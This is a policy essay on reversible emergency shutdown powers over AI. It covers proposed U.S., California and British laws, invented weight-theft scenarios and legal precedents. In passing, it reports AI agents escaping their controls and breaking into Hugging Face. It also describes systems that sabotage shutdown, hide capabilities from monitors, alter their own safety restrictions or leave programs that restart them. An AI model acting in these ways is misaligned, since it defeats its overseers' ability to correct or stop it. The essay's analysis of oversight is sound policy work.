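# When doing nothing is the irreversible choice in an AI emergency

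## Reversible emergency powers over AI and the objection to them

An emergency power over AI lets a government official order a company to restrict an AI system, or switch it off, before any court or legislature has examined the decision. Proposals from 2026 include the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the California plan described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither had become law by late November. An official with only hours to decide will sometimes decide wrongly, so one safeguard is to limit such orders to steps that can be undone, such as suspending a model but keeping its files, and to settle disputes about the order later.

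Some AI emergencies, though, may do irreversible damage. If a thief is copying a powerful model, an official who can only order a pause may find within hours that pausing no longer helps.

### Weights, inference and copies

A modern AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Its developer starts with random values and adjusts them on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, until the model produces useful output. This is expensive (the House bill would cover only systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing), but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive.

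Inference means running the model, which involves loading its weights onto chips and computing an answer to a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this without asking the developer. It takes far fewer chips than training did, and cloud companies rent them by the hour.

A hosted model is one whose weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, while users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse one customer, disable one function or stop inference for everybody. However, there is no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines.

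Shutting down all of a developer's own servers will not stop a copy of its AI system running on somebody else's computer. Anyone who wants to stop that copy has to go through other parties, such as the data centre's owner or the network's operator. In their policymakers' guide *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call these parties "intervention owners" and note that the one with technical control over a given switch need not be the technology's developer or owner.

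Weights can leave the developer's computers in several ways. Weight theft is the copying of a model's weights without the owner's consent. Open release is the developer's own decision to publish them. In autonomous spread, an AI system copies itself to, or runs itself on, computers that its operator did not choose. Loss of control is a broader term for an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator. According to Axios, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A rival can also train a model with the same abilities without copying any weights. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to many holders, whether through theft, open release or imitation.

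### Fast orders

A fast order is a binding government order that takes effect before a court or legislature reviews it. Under the House bill, for instance, a company's petition against an order would not suspend it.

This sequence matters because the window, meaning the time between the first usable warning and the moment the harm becomes permanent, can be shorter than ordinary legal process takes. That process involves notice, a hearing and time for a judge to read the papers. If the window is four hours, a procedure that takes four days will finish too late to prevent the harm.

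Skipping the hearing removes the check that normally catches an official's mistake before it does damage. The reversible-only rule compensates by limiting fast orders to reversible, narrowly specified steps. A court that reviews a mistaken suspension a week later can lift it, so the mistake causes only a week's disruption, but if the order destroyed something, the court could at best award money. "Narrowly specified" means that the order names the system, the action and the company that must carry it out, so an official cannot simply demand "all necessary measures".

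OpenAI's internal procedure rests on similar reasoning. According to Axios, when the company's monitoring flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default is workable because an unnecessary pause does little harm, but few companies would adopt it for an action that is hard to undo, such as wiping a disk.

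Requiring emergency orders to be reversible limits what they may do but leaves many other questions open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers for not yet specifying who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

### What counts as reversible

A step is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with modest effort and expense, and soon enough for the restoration to be worthwhile. An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of something or destroying hardware.

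| Step | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending access to a hosted model while keeping the weights | Yes, the developer restarts inference | Lost use and revenue during the suspension | Minutes to hours |
| Isolating a network | Yes for the connection, not always for what relied on it | Depends on who else was using it | Minutes to hours |
| Deleting a stolen copy | Yes for the model, from the owner's original; no for anything else on the disk, unless someone saved it | Usually small | Hours |
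| Destroying chips | Only by buying new ones | Full replacement price | As long as the manufacturer's queue |

Suspending an AI model is easily reversible if the suspension is short. A developer whose model is restored after three days has lost three days of business. After a year, its customers have signed with a competitor and some of its engineers have left, so lifting the order restores the model but not the business. A step is therefore reversible only for a limited time, and an order with no end date can become irreversible without any further action.

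The difficulty with network measures is their breadth. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that a network-level measure can block a single address or cut the links between many, just as a physical measure can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures risk more collateral damage. Blocking one address inconveniences its user, but cutting off a data centre may also take down a hospital's booking system, and restoring the connection would not give patients back the appointments they missed.

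Deleting a stolen copy of an AI model's weights is often harmless, because the rightful owner still has the original and could recreate the deleted file in an afternoon. It is not harmless if the thief has trained the copy further, since that version may exist nowhere else, or if an official has the wrong machine and deletes a stranger's only records. So the same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on facts the official may not have. Saving an image of the disk first would make the deletion reversible either way, but it would also leave the government with another copy of the weights.

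Destroying chips shows why being able to restore what was lost is too weak a test of reversibility. Chips are interchangeable, so a company with enough money and time can replace every one, and destroying them would pass the test. But replacing them takes so much money and time that, for the company, the destruction is effectively irreversible.

### A model copied out overnight

An official's choice to do nothing also has consequences, and the same tests apply to them. In an invented case, a developer's model weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 22:00 an intruder begins copying them out at 300 megabits per second, slowly enough to hide among ordinary traffic. The full copy will take about seven hours and 25 minutes, finishing a little before 05:30.

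At 01:00 the company's monitoring software flags the traffic. About 400 gigabytes of the model's weights have already gone out, roughly 40 percent of the file, and a model missing more than half its weights is close to useless. The security team calls a government duty officer, but the company's managers believe the traffic is a scheduled backup and do not want to interrupt it. The transfer will finish in just under four and a half hours.

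The officer could order the company to cut the outgoing connection. That step passes every test, because if the managers are right, it only makes a backup run late. Instead, she decides to wait for the managers to check.

If the managers are wrong, her decision to wait fails all three tests. At 22:00 the developer has the only copy of the weights. By 05:30 the intruder has another and can duplicate it in places nobody knows about, so finding and deleting one copy would not show that it was the last. No amount of money can restore the earlier state, because the stolen model still works even if the developer retrains its own or replaces it with a better one. There is also no date by which the earlier state returns. The theft may matter less after a few years, once weaker and cheaper models have caught up, but the harm would have faded without anyone reversing it. Destroying chips does better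 on these tests, since a company can at least order more.

All of this depends on the alarm being correct. If the traffic had been a backup, waiting would have been harmless, and at 01:00 the officer did not know whether it was. Still, the reversible-only rule did no harm at that hour, because it allowed a step that would have worked. The officer was at fault for not taking it.

In another version of the story, the rule constrains the response. Nobody notices anything until 05:40, when investigators trace a complete copy to a machine at a small hosting company. The intruder is already sending it to a second machine at a gigabit per second, which will take two hours and 13 minutes. The hosting company's staff do not answer the phone, and the police need half a day to reach the building. The developer's engineers have found a way into the machine through the intruder's own badly secured tools.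 They can interrupt the transfer, but the intruder restarts it each time. They can also wipe the disk, but it holds other files, possibly the only copies of another customer's records, and there is no time to save an image of it first.

Isolating the machine would be reversible, but nobody available can do it in time. Wiping it is possible but may be irreversible, so the reversible-only rule bars the officer from ordering it. By about 07:40 there are two copies, then four.

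### The objection and the answers to it

The objection is that a rule against irreversible steps can permit irreversible harm when the harm in an AI emergency becomes permanent as soon as the time to act runs out.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments making policy over years: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. An AI emergency forces the same choice in much less time. Reversible steps reduce the first risk, because officials can withdraw a measure that turns out to be useless. They do not remove the second risk when only a permanent measure would work.

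A false alarm is an emergency finding that later proves wrong or greatly overstated. Under-reaction is doing less, or acting later, than the danger warranted on the evidence available at the time. An officer who holds back when a warning has little evidence behind it has not under-reacted merely because the warning turns out to be right.

There are three main answers to the objection:

- **Keep the rule.** Officials may suspend, isolate and disconnect at once, and anything permanent waits for a judge. In the 05:40 case the officer keeps interrupting the transfer while someone wakes the court.
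- **Widen the power.** Officials may take whatever step the danger warrants and answer for it afterwards. The officer orders the wipe on her own judgement.
- **Allow narrow exceptions.** The rule stands, but the law defines in advance a few cases in which a fast order may include an irreversible step. The officer may order the wipe only if the facts match one of those definitions, for example that the copy is confirmed as stolen, the owner's original is safe, and no reversible step can work within the window.

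Much of the disagreement between these positions concerns fact, and a rough inequality shows where. Ignoring the modest cost of the reversible alternative, an irreversible step is worth taking when

p × d × H > K

Here p is the probability that the emergency is real, and H is the permanent harm it would cause if nobody stopped it. K is the permanent loss that the irreversible step causes whether or not the emergency is real, and d is the share of H that this step would prevent and the best reversible step would not.

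The objection depends on d, how much more likely an irreversible step is to prevent the harm than a reversible one. If disconnecting a machine would stop the theft as well as wiping it, d is zero, and no harm, however large, justifies the wipe. If the weights have already reached fifty machines, d is close to zero again, because wiping one of them comes too late to matter. Irreversible steps can be justified only in cases between these two. How often real emergencies fall in that range depends on networks, copying speeds and whether the right people can be reached in time.

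The other terms are just as uncertain. H depends on whether theft, release and autonomous spread are as permanent as they look, or whether owners can sometimes recover or contain what has escaped. The value of p depends on how often emergency findings prove false, and on whether an official at 05:40 can tell when one is false. For a single night, K is the contents of a disk. A legislature writing a standing power has to count K over every time officials will use it, including the times they use it badly or for some other purpose.

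Someone who expects false alarms to be common, misuse to be likely and d to be small will keep the rule. Someone who expects windows of an hour or two, and thefts that disconnection cannot stop, will want officials to have more power. Supporters of narrow exceptions think the dangerous middle ground exists but is small. They must also show that legislators can define it in terms that an official can check within the window and a less scrupulous official cannot stretch.

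## The case for allowing only reversible steps

A defender of the reversible-only rule can grant that an AI emergency may do permanent harm. The defence rests on four claims:

- Officials know little in the first hours.
- Somebody can correct a mistaken order if it destroyed nothing.
- A pause leaves the permanent decision to slower institutions, which will make it better.
- A power that leaves nothing permanent behind is less useful to an official who wants to entrench himself.

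### What officials know in the first hours

At 01:00 the duty officer in the overnight theft had a single alarm, and the company's managers thought a backup had triggered it. Even excellent monitoring software would have left her unsure. Suppose thefts happen on one night in 10,000, and the software detects 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm on one ordinary night in 1,000. Over 10,000 nights it will raise an average of about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Because thefts are so rare, any single alarm has only about an 8 percent chance of being real.

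A little investigation can change that probability a lot. It falls almost to zero if an engineer finds that the data is going to the company's backup address, and it rises steeply if the data is going to a server nobody recognises. An official may therefore make a much better decision at 02:00 than at 01:00.

Real incidents can stay confusing for longer. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, described a model that "went rogue" and escaped its test environment. Four days later, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system had done what its operators directed it to do and had found security holes along the way. OpenAI said the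 breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). All three accounts agree that there was a break-in, but they differ on whether anybody had lost control. If an official had needed to decide that week whether to delete the model, her choice would have depended heavily on which account she heard first.

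When an officer cannot rule out either a backup or a theft, the uncertainty is a reason to take a step that is acceptable in both cases. At 01:00 there was one, since cutting the connection would stop a thief and only delay a backup. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to allow only reversible steps, because an 8 percent chance of a very large harm is a serious danger. Where no step is acceptable in both cases, poor information gives an official no reason to prefer inaction.

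### Undoing a mistaken order

A court reviewing an emergency order needs evidence of whether the official was right and, if the official was wrong, something to restore. Deleting a model can remove both. The weights and logs are the best evidence of how the system behaved, because investigators can run a saved copy in isolation and see whether it repeats the behavior. Without them, a company may be unable to prove that the order was a mistake, and the government loses what it could have learned if the order was right.

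The AI Kill Switch Act reflects this concern. The bill would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records the system produces as it runs. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the purpose of keeping such records is to learn from failures.

Allowing only reversible steps may also lead companies to report problems sooner and more frankly. The company usually knows first that something is wrong, and its managers decide when and how frankly to tell officials. They have a strong reason to wait until they are certain if a report could lead to the deletion of a product worth billions of dollars, and less reason if the worst outcome is a week's suspension. This is a conjecture about incentives, and managers also fear publicity and lawsuits, which a reversible order does nothing to reduce.

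Lifting a mistaken suspension does not recover the business lost in the meantime. A legislature can reduce this problem by providing for compensation, which also gives officials a reason to be careful. Of the three 2026 proposals discussed below, only the British one mentions compensation.

### Time for slower institutions

A rule allowing only reversible steps lets an official leave permanent decisions to a judge or legislature, who can make them once investigators have found out what happened.

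An invented example shows when allowing only reversible steps works. A model has begun to act outside its operators' control on the developer's own servers. Deleting the model, which cost $100 million to make, would certainly end the danger. If the danger is real and nobody stops it, it will cause $1 billion in harm. Suspending the model for a day costs $2 million, and by the end of that day investigators will know whether the danger is real. If it is, a court then orders the deletion.

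The suspension may fail, for instance because the system has left a hidden program that restarts it. Suppose that it holds in nine real emergencies out of ten, and that when it fails the full harm follows. The expected costs are:

| Chance that the danger is real | Delete at once | Suspend, then decide | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | $100 million | $17 million | $80 million |
| 50 percent | $100 million | $97 million | $500 million |
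| 90 percent | $100 million | $173 million | $900 million |

At 8 percent, suspending the model is far cheaper than deleting it, because the investigators will usually find nothing and the developer will restart it. At 50 percent, the two options cost almost the same. At 90 percent, deletion is cheaper, because a day's investigation will probably confirm what the official already believes, and a failed suspension costs a billion dollars.

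The result depends heavily on how reliable the suspension is. If it always holds, suspending first costs less than immediate deletion unless the official is more than 98 percent sure that the danger is real. If it holds only 80 percent of the time, suspending first costs $142 million at even odds, and immediate deletion is better. A defender of the rule therefore has to show that reversible steps usually hold for as long as the slower institutions need.

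Those institutions also have to take up the question, or a suspension meant to last a week will continue because nobody has to end it. Ackerman (2004), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution*. Writing about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, he feared that each new attack would bring another round of repressive laws that outlasted the danger.

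In his scheme the executive may declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that the legislature needs to meet and consider it. The emergency then lapses unless a majority of legislators vote to continue it for about two months. Each further two-month extension needs a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80.

In the 435-seat U.S. House of Representatives, with every member voting, the government would need 218 votes at first, then 261, then 305 and finally 348, or 80 percent. The vote at 80 percent would come a little over six months after the declaration, and 88 opponents could end the emergency. Party loyalty can often hold a bare majority together for years, but a government can rarely keep 80 percent unless many of its opponents also believe the danger continues.

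Ackerman's scheme limits how long an emergency lasts, but it also needs the reversible-only rule, which limits what officials may do during the emergency. Legislators who vote down an emergency in its second week can end a suspension, but they cannot bring back a model that an official deleted in the first week.

A national legislature is poorly suited to deciding whether one company's model should restart, and a court could do that better. For AI, the more useful part of Ackerman's design is that the order lapses unless someone outside the executive acts to continue it, so the government has to make its case again as better evidence arrives.

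### Why a temporary power is harder to abuse

Emergency powers attract people who want to keep them. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) describes an old way of limiting that danger, which began with the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. In a grave crisis, the consuls could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. He could set aside ordinary rights and procedures to deal with the threat, but he could not use the office to change the constitution. His task was to restore the earlier order, and the ordinary rules applied again when he left.

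Ferejohn and Pasquino also observe that established democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses of their constitutions and instead pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers. The AI proposals of 2026 are statutes of this kind, or recommendations for them. Statutes don't expire by default, so their drafters have to write in the limits that a six-month term once supplied.

Allowing only reversible steps limits how far an official can abuse emergency powers. Suppose an official wants to help a favoured AI company. With the power to order models deleted, he could put its main competitor out of business in an evening. If he can only suspend the competitor's model, it returns once a court lifts the order. He can still do damage, but he cannot make the suspension last without the cooperation of judges or legislators.

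Allowing only reversible steps gives incomplete protection against abuse, because even a short suspension can have permanent effects. An official could suspend a model in the last week of an election campaign because an opposing party depends on it, and restoring the model afterwards would not undo the effect on the election. The rule works best against abuse when suspensions have a short time limit, since a long one can ruin a company, and when a court can act within days.

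Thierer doubts that even reversible powers are worth having. He told Reason that a government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions, and that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to stop at the government's safety standard when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. As a supporting example, the article argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back the U.S. commercial drone industry. That is evidence about slow licensing rules and bears much less on whether officials would misuse an order that lasts for days. Still, his argument gives a reason to prefer the reversible-only rule to a wider power, since anyone who expects frequent misuse should want each instance to do as little lasting damage as possible.

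### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of the main proposals of 2026 states the reversible-only rule outright. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest in one respect, because it requires the company to keep the weights.

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If both chambers have not passed it by then, it lapses and must be reintroduced. The sponsors want a purpose-built power partly because, as Lieu's office complains, the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

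Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident, and all of them must happen outside structured testing:

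- Someone or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

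The words "has occurred" in the emergency power rule out an order that rests only on a prediction. The drafters used broader language for civil actions, which the attorney general may bring when the secretary believes that a company's violation of the act has occurred, is occurring "or is about to occur".

This restriction is less severe than it looks, because three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. A system that tampers with its monitoring software meets the test even if it harms nobody. The exclusion for testing may matter more. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the breach that prompted it.

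Once an incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This "may include" stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down, all of which are reversible if brief. The text does not plainly settle whether the secretary could also order irreversible steps, such as destroying hardware. Because "may include" normally introduces examples, a government lawyer could argue that proportionality is the only real limit, so a severe enough incident would justify such an order. The company's lawyer would answer that the listed steps show the kind of action Congress had in mind, and courts do often read general words in light of the examples that follow them.

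The duty to preserve a model's weights rules out obeying an order to delete them. The company keeps the weights, so the order does not give the government a copy. But no similar duty protects chips or customers' files.

The bill's weakest point is how long a review can take. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that uses its full 48 hours may wait a week for a decision from the same official who issued the order. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer first. Federal law generally allows a court to postpone an agency's action while reviewing it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

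The order also has no expiry date. The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. The secretary has no duty to lift the order when the danger ends. If the court is slow, a mistaken suspension could therefore last for months, long enough to do permanent commercial damage. Under Ackerman's default, the order would instead end after a fixed number of days unless a court or Congress extended it.

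### California's recommendations

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026, after the agents' attacks, he ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require one.

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Turkish news agency Anadolu, officials would need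 compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to block it temporarily.

Unlike the House bill, this standard would let officials act before an incident happens. The plan also limits officials in ways the House bill does not. The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and after each order the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. Requiring the state to lift an order when the danger passes is still a weaker limit than a fixed end date, because the officials who issued the order will usually be the first to judge whether the danger is over.

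The plan also tells officials to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. In most cases this would have the same effect as the reversible-only rule, since a suspension restricts a company less than a deletion. But if no reversible step is sufficient, the least restrictive sufficient measure is an irreversible one, and the recommendation, read literally, would allow it. A legislature that wants the reversible-only rule has to add it separately.

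Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could intervene when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it". This lets the developer, which knows its own system better, act first, but it gives officials one more fact to establish in a short time. In the overnight theft, the managers thought there was nothing to act on, which is different from refusing to act, and the officer would have had to decide whether that met the condition.

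The recommendations are not binding, and California currently has no such power. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation. He wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January if they do not finish in time, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

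Congress could still narrow what California may do. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would limit other parts of California's plan, but emergency shutdown is not on the list. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place.

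### The British clause

The British proposal departs furthest from the rule. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP working with the campaign group ControlAI, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support it.

The clause in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let ministers make regulations giving the secretary of state power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The secretary of state could not order a shutdown under the clause until ministers had made the regulations.

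The secretary of state would have seven days to lay a report on an order before Parliament and would have to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not require a vote or set an end date for the shutdown. The regulations would require the data centre to complete a review and put preventive measures in place before it resumed operations, so even a mistaken shutdown might take some time to undo.

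A second power is much broader. The regulations could allow the secretary of state, or someone they name, to act directly if an operator appears to be breaching its duties or about to breach them. That person could close premises, turn off systems and "take any other action necessary" to control the risk. The wording does not require the action to be reversible. The safeguard comes afterwards, when the operator may apply to the High Court, which can vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. This is close to the approach of giving officials wide powers and making them account for their use later.

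The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. The bill then moved to the House of Lords, where UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records the changes members had proposed up to 26 August, when none of the bill was law. Baroness Kidron's amendment takes a different approach to permanent harm. The government's AI Security Institute would have to approve certain AI products as incapable of, among other things, evading shutdown or dangerously copying themselves before a company could offer them in the United Kingdom. This check would happen before any emergency, when there is still time to hold a hearing.

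### The overnight theft under the three proposals

All three proposals concentrate on an AI system that misbehaves while a company or data centre is running it, so they are poorly suited to a human thief. The House bill's orders go only to a "covered entity", which must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and meet other tests. Neither a thief nor a small hosting company qualifies. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, so the department could not carry out the step itself. California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

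Applied to the invented case, the proposals give these results:

| Proposal | 01:00: cut the developer's outgoing connection | 05:40: wipe the stolen copy at the hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because copying by a human intruder is not a covered incident | No, because neither the thief nor the host is a covered entity |
| California recommendations | Possibly, if the evidence is compelling and the developer will not act | Doubtful, because the plan works mainly through developers and their cloud providers |
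| British clause | Only if an AI system contributed to the break-in | Only if an AI system contributed and the host is breaching its duties |

The wipe at 05:40 is the step the reversible-only rule forbids, but under the House bill the officer could not order it even if Congress repealed every limit on what an order may contain. Her problem at 01:00 is worse, because the rule would let her cut the connection but the bill probably would not.

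## The case that the rule leads to doing too little

At 05:40 the reversible-only rule makes the duty officer let the theft continue, because stopping it might destroy a stranger's records. Critics object that she has accepted one permanent loss to avoid another, and that nobody compared the two. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some harms from AI are permanent, or close to it. How far this holds for theft, open release and autonomous spread is disputed.
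2. The window can close before any court or legislature is able to act.
3. In some of those cases, no reversible step available in time will prevent the harm.
4. An official who follows the rule in such a case lets the harm happen, however large it is and however little it would cost to prevent.

Under the rule, the officer's answer is the same whether the disk holds a florist's old invoices or a hospital's only patient records, and whether the stolen model writes advertising copy or designs pathogens.

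A defender can reply that legislators made the comparison earlier, when they wrote the rule. They weighed the emergencies they expected against the likely mistakes, and concluded that officials with destructive powers would do more damage than they prevented. Many good rules work this way, such as speed limits, which apply even on empty roads because letting each driver judge would be worse overall. But the reply holds only if legislators counted the cost of inaction and the rule seldom fails when the stakes are high. Critics have some reason to doubt the second condition, since the intruders and AI systems best able to defeat a disconnection are probably also among the most dangerous.

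### The Lord Mayor and the forty houses

Lawyers knew this problem long before computers, mostly from fires. For centuries the main way to stop a fire spreading through a city was to pull down the houses in its path. Pulling them down is irreversible, and it proves unnecessary if the wind changes.

The best-known story of an official who hesitated appears in *Respublica v. Sparhawk*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1788. Chief Justice Thomas McKean wrote that during the Great Fire of London in 1666, the Lord Mayor refused to order or consent to the demolition of forty wooden houses because he feared being "answerable for a trespass", and that half the city burned as a result.

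On McKean's account, the Lord Mayor's fear was also legally mistaken. The opinion in *Respublica v. Sparhawk* lists old authorities that excuse emergency damage that would otherwise be unlawful, including razing houses to stop a fire, so the Lord Mayor already had an exception and did not rely on it. An exception for AI emergencies could fail in the same way, because an official who is unsure whether it covers her may act as if it did not exist.

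McKean was repeating a historian's account more than a century after the fire, and an eyewitness tells the story differently. Samuel Pepys, a naval official who kept a diary, saw the fire that Sunday and told the king that only pulling down houses could stop it. Pepys writes in *Sunday 2 September 1666* that the king sent him to the Lord Mayor, Sir Thomas Bludworth, with an order to spare no houses. Bludworth, exhausted, told Pepys that people would not obey him and that he had been pulling houses down, but the fire was moving faster than his men could work.

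Bludworth may have acted differently some hours earlier. The History of London's *In brief* says he came to the fire in the night and judged it too small to justify a firebreak. An article on the website Pepys' Diary blames his indecision for a critical delay. It dates the order for large-scale demolition to Sunday night, by which time the wind had spread the flames.

If Bludworth feared a lawsuit, clearer legal permission might have saved much of the city. If he misjudged the fire, he needed better information, and if his men were too slow, no legal power would have helped. A legal rule caused him to do too little only in the first case, so the fire illustrates the critics' argument well but is weak evidence for it.

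McKean's court had to settle a dispute about flour. In April 1777 Congress expected the British army to take Philadelphia, and officials moved provisions out of the city to a depot at Chestnut Hill. They gave the owners receipts and promised to return the goods. Some owners got their property back, but the British then captured the depot, along with 227 of the 323 barrels that had come from a man named Sparhawk. He claimed a little over £919. The court rejected the claim, holding that wartime necessity justified the removal and that it had no power to award the money.

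The officials chose a reversible step, but it still ended in a permanent loss for Sparhawk. Suspending an AI model carries a similar risk. The company keeps the weights so that it can restart the model later, and a thief can steal them in the meantime.

Later American courts also accepted destruction in an emergency. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), an official had a building blown up to stop a fire, and the California court wrote that individual property rights give way to "impending necessity". *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952) is closer to the case of stolen weights. The U.S. Army had destroyed an oil company's property in the Philippines to keep the advancing Japanese from using it, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had no right to compensation.

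These cases show that the law has long tolerated officials taking permanent steps when they had no time to ask a judge. The courts were deciding who should bear the loss afterwards, so the cases are not evidence that the officials usually chose well. A legislature that gave officials a similar power could still choose to pay compensation.

### Cedars and apple trees

The objection depends on treating inaction as a decision with its own consequences. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this idea clearly in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928).

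Cedar rust is a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It does not reduce a cedar's value, but it destroys apple leaves and fruit, and its spores travel at least two miles. Virginia had many millions of dollars invested in orchards and little commercial use for cedars. Its legislature therefore let the state entomologist order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. The owners in this case received $100 for removal and could keep the timber, but got nothing for the value of the standing trees.

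The cedars' owners argued that the state had taken their property without due process of law. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for the court, replied that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property. If the state had done nothing and let the disease ruin the orchards, he wrote, that would have been "nonetheless a choice". The state could therefore destroy the cedars to save property that the legislature judged to be worth more to the public.

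Fischel (2004), who studied the history of the case, singles out this remark as the notable part of a brief opinion. It removes a common defence of inaction. An official who could lawfully have stopped the stolen copy but left it alone cannot say that she merely stayed out of the matter.

The facts of the case give much less support to fast orders. The entomologist could act only after ten or more landowners had asked for an investigation and he had found that the cedars threatened an orchard. He then had to give the owner written notice of the facts. The owner could appeal to a court, which could hear every objection, and faced no penalty until a court had confirmed that the law applied. Cedar rust spreads slowly enough to leave time for these steps.

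The court also had evidence that cutting the trees was the only practical way to control the disease, and that the orchards were worth far more than the cedars. At 05:40 the officer does not know what is on the disk or whether wiping it will end the theft, since the intruder may have another copy. Stone's remark implies that she is making a choice, but she lacks most of the information Virginia had when it acted.

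### Guarding against one danger only

In *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law* (2012), Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, makes the same point about constitutional rules in general. Many of these rules are precautions against abuse of power, and their defenders justify them by describing how bad the abuse would be. Vermeule argues that this reasoning is incomplete because a precaution can create dangers too. He thinks rule-makers should weigh the risks of action and inaction together, a view he calls the "mature position", a phrase he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman.

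*Optimizing Constitutionalism* sorts the usual criticisms of precautions into four groups. All four apply to the reversible-only rule, though not equally well.

The critics' main argument is that the reversible-only rule lowers the risk that officials will wrongly destroy property but raises the risk that a stolen model will spread. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in the American debates of the 1780s. Opponents of a peacetime army feared that a government would use it against its own citizens, and he replied that a country without an army invites invasion. On this view, trying to prevent every abuse is a mistake, because even a power that does more good than harm will sometimes be abused.

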